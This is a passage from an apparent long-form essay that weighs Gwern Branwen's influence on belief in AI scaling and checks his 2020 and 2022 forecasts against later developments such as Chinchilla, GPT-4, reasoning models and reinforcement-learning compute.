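The two men also explain why scale works in similar ways. Amodei guesses that language contains a few very common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones, and that a larger network captures more of the tail. A tiny network learns that a sentence needs a verb, a slightly bigger one writes good sentences but poor paragraphs, and so on. Branwen describes a similar progression from letters to words to sense. But Amodei, who trained as a physicist, reached his explanation by analogy with the electrical noise in a resistor, and he calls it pure speculation. People who look at the outputs of the same models can easily reach the same explanation, so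 a resemblance between a researcher's views and Branwen's is weak evidence that one read the other.

Branwen may have had more influence on the vocabulary. Amodei had called the idea the "Big Blob of Compute", but he told the Council on Foreign Relations that what his group had noticed is today called scaling laws or the scaling hypothesis. In a 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked him what "the scaling hypothesis" now amounted to. That phrase is the title of Branwen's essay, and he may have popularised it. However, physicists had used it for decades in the study of phase transitions, and several of the people who measured the scaling laws were physicists.

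### Readers outside the laboratories

Michael Nielsen shared Branwen's comment about the rival laboratories in 2020 and publicly recommended his writing again in 2022. Matt Clifford, a British investor, publicly recommended it in 2023, the year he helped the British government prepare its AI Safety Summit. Patel reprinted an excerpt from the essay beside "The Bitter Lesson" in *The Scaling Era* (Stripe Press, 2025).

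Patel's choice adds little to his introduction, since both come from him. Nielsen and Clifford are separate witnesses, and Clifford was close to policymakers. But a recommendation shows only that someone found a text worth reading, not whether it changed their mind. By 2023, ChatGPT had also given officials a much more obvious reason to take language models seriously.

Figures for Branwen's general popularity are no better as evidence of his influence on belief in scaling. By his own account, the most visited thing he wrote was a guide to buying drugs on Silk Road, an online black market, which drew hundreds of thousands of hits. Nothing else on his site has drawn nearly as many. He received more than $100,000 in donations in the few years after Patel's interview, but some donors may have been drawn by his writing on other subjects, such as catnip.

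### The case against him

When the interview came out in November 2024, critics on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, argued that leading researchers had not relied on Branwen and that he popularises work he had no part in creating.

The first objection is right about the people who led the field in 2020, since Branwen was learning from them, but it is weaker for people who became important later. Douglas was a consultant doing research at night when he read the essay, and by 2024 Brown described him as central to Gemini. An essay is most likely to influence readers who have not yet committed to a line of work, and critics who look only at researchers who were already eminent will miss those readers.

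Branwen does not seem to claim the idea of scaling as his own. The summary at the head of his essay ends by saying that the deep learning revolution "has begun as foretold", which suggests that others had predicted it. His contribution was to notice results that others had overlooked and see what they had in common. Besides the Baidu paper, he likes to cite BigGAN, an image generator that researchers scaled to 300 million images. He told Patel that people still insist that networks of this type cannot handle more than a few million. He did none of these experiments, but many specialists had not put the results together, and he thinks that is largely why they misjudged GPT-3.

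A populariser can still change who goes to work at a lab. Douglas is one documented case, and Jones, who learned from Branwen as well as from GPT-3 and later joined Anthropic, is a plausible second. These two cases are enough to show that Branwen had some effect on the people building AI, but too few to establish Patel's "deeply". That would take many more such people, or evidence that the ones he reached changed what their employers did. A survey asking people who joined the labs between 2020 and 2022 what had convinced them, and when, would be better evidence than podcast introductions.

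## "Gwern was right": the claim checked against his forecasts

People who say that Branwen shaped the field often mean partly that he predicted where it would go. The exact words "Gwern was right" are rare in print, but there are close variants. Patel's 2024 interview with Branwen was titled "Anonymous Writer Who Predicted AI Trajectory On $12K/year Salary". In April 2023 Matt Clifford called the essay "still essential reading" and said he had probably shared it more than any other post, in a tweet listed on upcarta, a site that collects recommendations. The closest match to the phrase is in the essay itself, where Branwen wrote of the earlier believers in scaling, "I was wrong and they were right".

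Branwen's forecasts of how language models would improve were good, but his guesses about how companies would react were poor. Whether he correctly explained why the models would improve is unsettled.

### Shane Legg's dates

The most striking forecast credited to Branwen was misattributed. The entry *Gwern Branwen* on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, said he had forecast generalist AI systems by about 2019, human-level agents by 2025 and AGI by 2030. In April 2026 the site's automated fact-checker checked the cited source, a Hacker News thread, and found no such forecast there.

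The dates appear in the Patel interview, where Branwen recalled what he used to read on Legg's blog. At the time, Branwen himself placed AGI well past 2050. His estimate started to fall only after AlexNet, by about two years for every year that passed.

For the first date, we have Legg's own words in a post from the end of 2011, which *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis* quotes. He expected "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years", by which he meant a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, essentially all of it learned rather than programmed. *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis* describes GPT-2, from 2019, as arguably vindicating the spirit of this forecast. That is generous, because GPT-2 handled only text.

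Branwen adopted a date in August 2024, when he told Patel that "the Anthropic timeline of 2028" was a good starting point for personal planning. It is too early to judge whether that date is right.

### The forecasts of 2020

Branwen's central forecast was that scaling would keep working past GPT-3, and it did. GPT-4, released in 2023, was far more capable than GPT-3 and took roughly 100 times as much compute to train. Branwen had told readers to expect increases of 100 to 1,000 times.

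Many specialists made worse forecasts than Branwen. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in mid-2022 thought it would be years before AI could write an essay for a high-school history class, or beat an expert at answering questions that anyone can look up. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do such things within months. But Branwen's forecast was easier to get right, because he said that new abilities would keep arriving without saying which ones. When he asked himself that question, he answered "I don't know". He was also extending a trend that he had doubted until GPT-3 came out.

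Branwen's forecast that models with trillions of parameters were feasible and would be useful came true, but in a form that he discounted. Google had trained the Switch Transformer, with 1.6 trillion parameters, by early 2021, and in 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a widely used model with about a trillion. Both are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its parameters at a time, less than a fifth as many as GPT-3. Branwen had little respect for the total parameter counts of such models, and in 2022 he mocked people who boasted about them.

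His most specific forecast concerned WinoGrande, a benchmark that tests common sense by asking which of two things a sentence refers to. "Eyeballing the graphs", he thought models would solve it by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. GPT-4 came close, scoring 87.5% against about 94% for people. But OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's size, so nobody outside the company can say how it compares with his 10 trillion figure. *Retrospective on GPT-4 Predictions After the Release of GPT-4* could check only some of its author's forecasts for the same reason. Those forecasts had used scaling laws to predict the model's properties a month before its release.

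Branwen's method was also weak here. Scaling laws predict only the loss, and *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* warns that benchmark scores can't be derived directly from them. Anyone projecting WinoGrande performance in 2020 had scores from eight model sizes but no law connecting them.

Branwen's failed forecast was about how organisations would respond to GPT-3. He thought it unlikely that many would change their research philosophy because of it, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". He still looked right after five months, when no one had announced another dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with more than 17 billion parameters. By May 2022 he described DeepMind and Google Brain as prioritising scaling. By the end of 2024 there were about 20 models trained with GPT-4's level of compute, including some from France, China and Saudi Arabia.

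Elsewhere in the essay he asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race, with people calmly discussing models 100 times the size that could handle video and photographs and serve as the backbone of agents trained on thousands of tasks, such as coding. In October 2025 he added the note "Roughly, yes." The description fits later systems well, but in 2020 he only posed it as a question, and he answered no in the summary at the top of the essay.

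### More data, fewer parameters

In 2022 DeepMind found that the field had been building its models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. The compute needed to train a language model is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A laboratory with a fixed budget must therefore choose between a bigger network and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had favoured the network. Given ten times the compute, their formulas implied about 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much data. DeepMind's new measurements implied that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

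DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. It was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3.

Branwen changed his forecast accordingly. In 2020 he had expected models to grow into the trillions of parameters. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* he predicted instead that parameter counts would stop rising and that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion, would remain the largest dense model. He may well have been right, since Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion, but several companies no longer publish their parameter counts.

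The scaling hypothesis survived because it had included data and compute from the start. Gwern had even complained in the original essay that GPT-3's training data was "tiny". Readers who concluded only that networks should get bigger would have spent their money badly.

### The forecasts of 2022

*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* also contains many forecasts for 2023 and 2024. A third party evaluated them in October 2024, and Branwen links to the evaluation at the top of the post. He has marked many of them himself in bracketed notes, some as late as 2025.

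| Forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques that have a model reason in steps will keep bringing large gains | OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason this way, in September 2024 | Right |
| Video generation will be the next problem to fall | OpenAI demonstrated Sora in February 2024 | Right |
| Someone will get around to generating music | Suno and Udio did, and were sued | Right |
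| Automated theorem proving may be close to a sudden advance | DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad | Right, though he said only "perhaps" |
| Neural networks will take over the analysis of tables of data | Branwen calls this "largely true" and says that specialists in older methods deny it | Disputed |
| The largest vision models will resist images altered to fool them | Branwen says that researchers abandoned the question | Not shown |
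| Successors to Gato, a DeepMind model for many kinds of task, may suddenly provide ready-made agents | Google merged its laboratories and set them to work on Gemini | Not by 2024 |
| China is probably overrated | Chinese companies had models with GPT-4's level of compute by 2024 | Doubtful |
| Self-driving cars will make no major progress | Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024 | Wrong |
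| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models | Google, Meta and others released chatbots after ChatGPT | Wrong |

Branwen has since defended Waymo against a critic, arguing that only the best self-driving car matters when judging whether such cars exist, and by that standard his own forecast failed.

He calls the last forecast in the table his "most important wrong prediction". He says ChatGPT created a "Sputnik moment" that panicked the large companies, and that no one can predict such moments. This excuses him for missing the date but only partly for missing the possibility, because in 2020 he had asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a Sputnik moment. He also counts ChatGPT as fulfilling another forecast, that there would be at least one development nobody had ordered, but a forecast of some unspecified surprise can hardly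 fail.

Branwen attached no probabilities to his forecasts, so counting the ones that came true can't measure his accuracy. He also ended the post by warning that most of what readers were imagining would not happen within two years.

Other people who forecast from scaling trends have a similar record, and they seem to find it easier to extend a trend than to predict how companies will respond to it. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, a review of forecasts that Kokotajlo published in 2021, judges his specific technical claims generally more accurate than his claims about society, and concludes that he underestimated what models would be able to do. *Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard* grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, four as undecided and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

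### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Much of the progress since 2024 has come from two newer uses of compute: reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for correct answers, and letting the model write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2025, updated October 2026), a guide by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists four drivers of progress: larger base models, training in reasoning, more thinking time, and software that lets models carry out tasks in many steps. Of these, only larger base models match the strong form of the scaling hypothesis.

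Branwen did expect something like the others. His 2020 essay borrowed an image from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which learning from raw data is the cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. He told Patel that when large reinforcement-learning projects fizzled out, he had wondered whether he was too optimistic about AI, until GPT supplied the cake. In 2022 he suggested that a model could invent hard problems and train on the answers it gave most often, which is close in spirit to what laboratories later did.

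The new methods turn compute into ability at very different rates. OpenAI's charts for o1 show its scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Giving the model 100 times as much compute for thinking raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much compute.

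Reinforcement learning compares even less well with ordinary training on text. A hundredfold increase in compute for text training, about the step from one GPT generation to the next, is worth roughly a thousandfold increase in thinking. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does, so matching that step would take about a millionfold increase. The early increases were cheap because reinforcement learning at first added only about 1% to the cost of training. By July 2025 xAI appeared to be spending as much compute on reinforcement learning as on the rest of Grok 4's training. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply the total cost of training by 5.5.

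Progress has not slowed, contrary to what these figures suggested. Broad indexes of AI capability have kept rising exponentially, and have even accelerated, although ordinary training on text has grown much more slowly than before. The figures come from a few charts, some with the numbers removed from an axis, and they point to a slowdown only if reinforcement learning does not become more efficient.

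Whether all this confirms the hypothesis depends on how one states it. The strong form needs revising after recent progress, because larger networks were not enough and someone had to work out how to train models to reason. A looser version, that compute matters more than ingenuity, fits the evidence very well, but it is hard to see what could refute it, since every method uses compute. Branwen's 2024 summary, that intelligence is only "search over Turing machines" (a search through possible programs), is similarly hard to refute.

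The sceptics' record is mixed too. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist named Branwen among those who thought GPT would lead to AGI. Nostalgebraist predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. The second prediction has failed badly. OpenAI's reasoning models improved from about 26% to 88% on a version of AIME as reinforcement learning grew ten-thousandfold. Nostalgebraist's defenders can say that he was writing about model size, and that much of this gain came from something other than size.

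Bouchard (2025) objects in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* that general intelligence means learning quickly from little experience, whereas current systems acquire many skills very slowly. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well below one in 1,000, which looks far too confident after many forecasts of slow progress have failed. But the objection points to a real gap in Branwen's case. He wrote in his essay that large models become "dramatically more sample-efficient", meaning they learn from fewer examples. In 2024 he told Patel that he argued one day that language models were sample-efficient compared with people, and argued the opposite the next.

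### An unsettled mechanism

Branwen explains scaling as countless small sub-models averaging out to a simple solution, but there are other explanations. *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) looks for the cause in the data. Some patterns in a dataset account for much of its variation and others for very little. A network learns each pattern at a speed proportional to its share of the variation, so its error falls along a curve that depends on how the patterns' sizes are distributed. Mathematicians can prove this for simple linear networks, and the essay conjectures that ordinary networks behave almost the same way. Its evidence includes artificial datasets whose different structure produces different scaling laws. This account explains the shape of the curve better than Branwen's does, but it leaves open whether learning the last and smallest patterns requires reasoning,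 which is what he cared about.

Researchers also dispute whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *The scaling hypothesis: evidence for and against* describes how Wei and colleagues reported such jumps in 2022 and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied a year later that many of them resulted from the way the tests were scored. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is correct. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its score rises from 3% to 59%. The abrupt abilities Branwen wrote about may often be smooth improvements of this kind, although a user who needs the right total will still notice the jump.

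Six years after the essay, *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) treats the benefits of size as the foundation of the AI industry. It also warns that practitioners know many of the details from experience but lack a good theory of them.

### Accuracy without influence

A correct forecast shows that Branwen judged the evidence well, but other people could read the same evidence. Scaling laws let a laboratory estimate roughly how good a model will be before spending many millions of dollars on it, so executives who had that estimate did not need an essay to conclude that larger models would keep improving. His explanation of why scaling works doesn't help to trace his influence either, because companies can build larger models without agreeing on why they work.

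We can learn more about his influence from his wrong forecasts. If the essay had already persuaded the large companies, they would have had much less reason to panic about ChatGPT.

Readers can also be influenced by an argument and end up wrong. *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (2023) describes its author's failed 2020 prediction, made on Facebook, that AGI was one to three years away. The author recalls that Branwen's maxim that one can prove the presence of an ability but not its absence "seemed solid" at the time, because whenever someone said that GPT-3 could not do a task, someone else would find a prompt that made it work. The maxim is a good reason to distrust a single failed test, but it puts no upper limit on what a model might be able to do.
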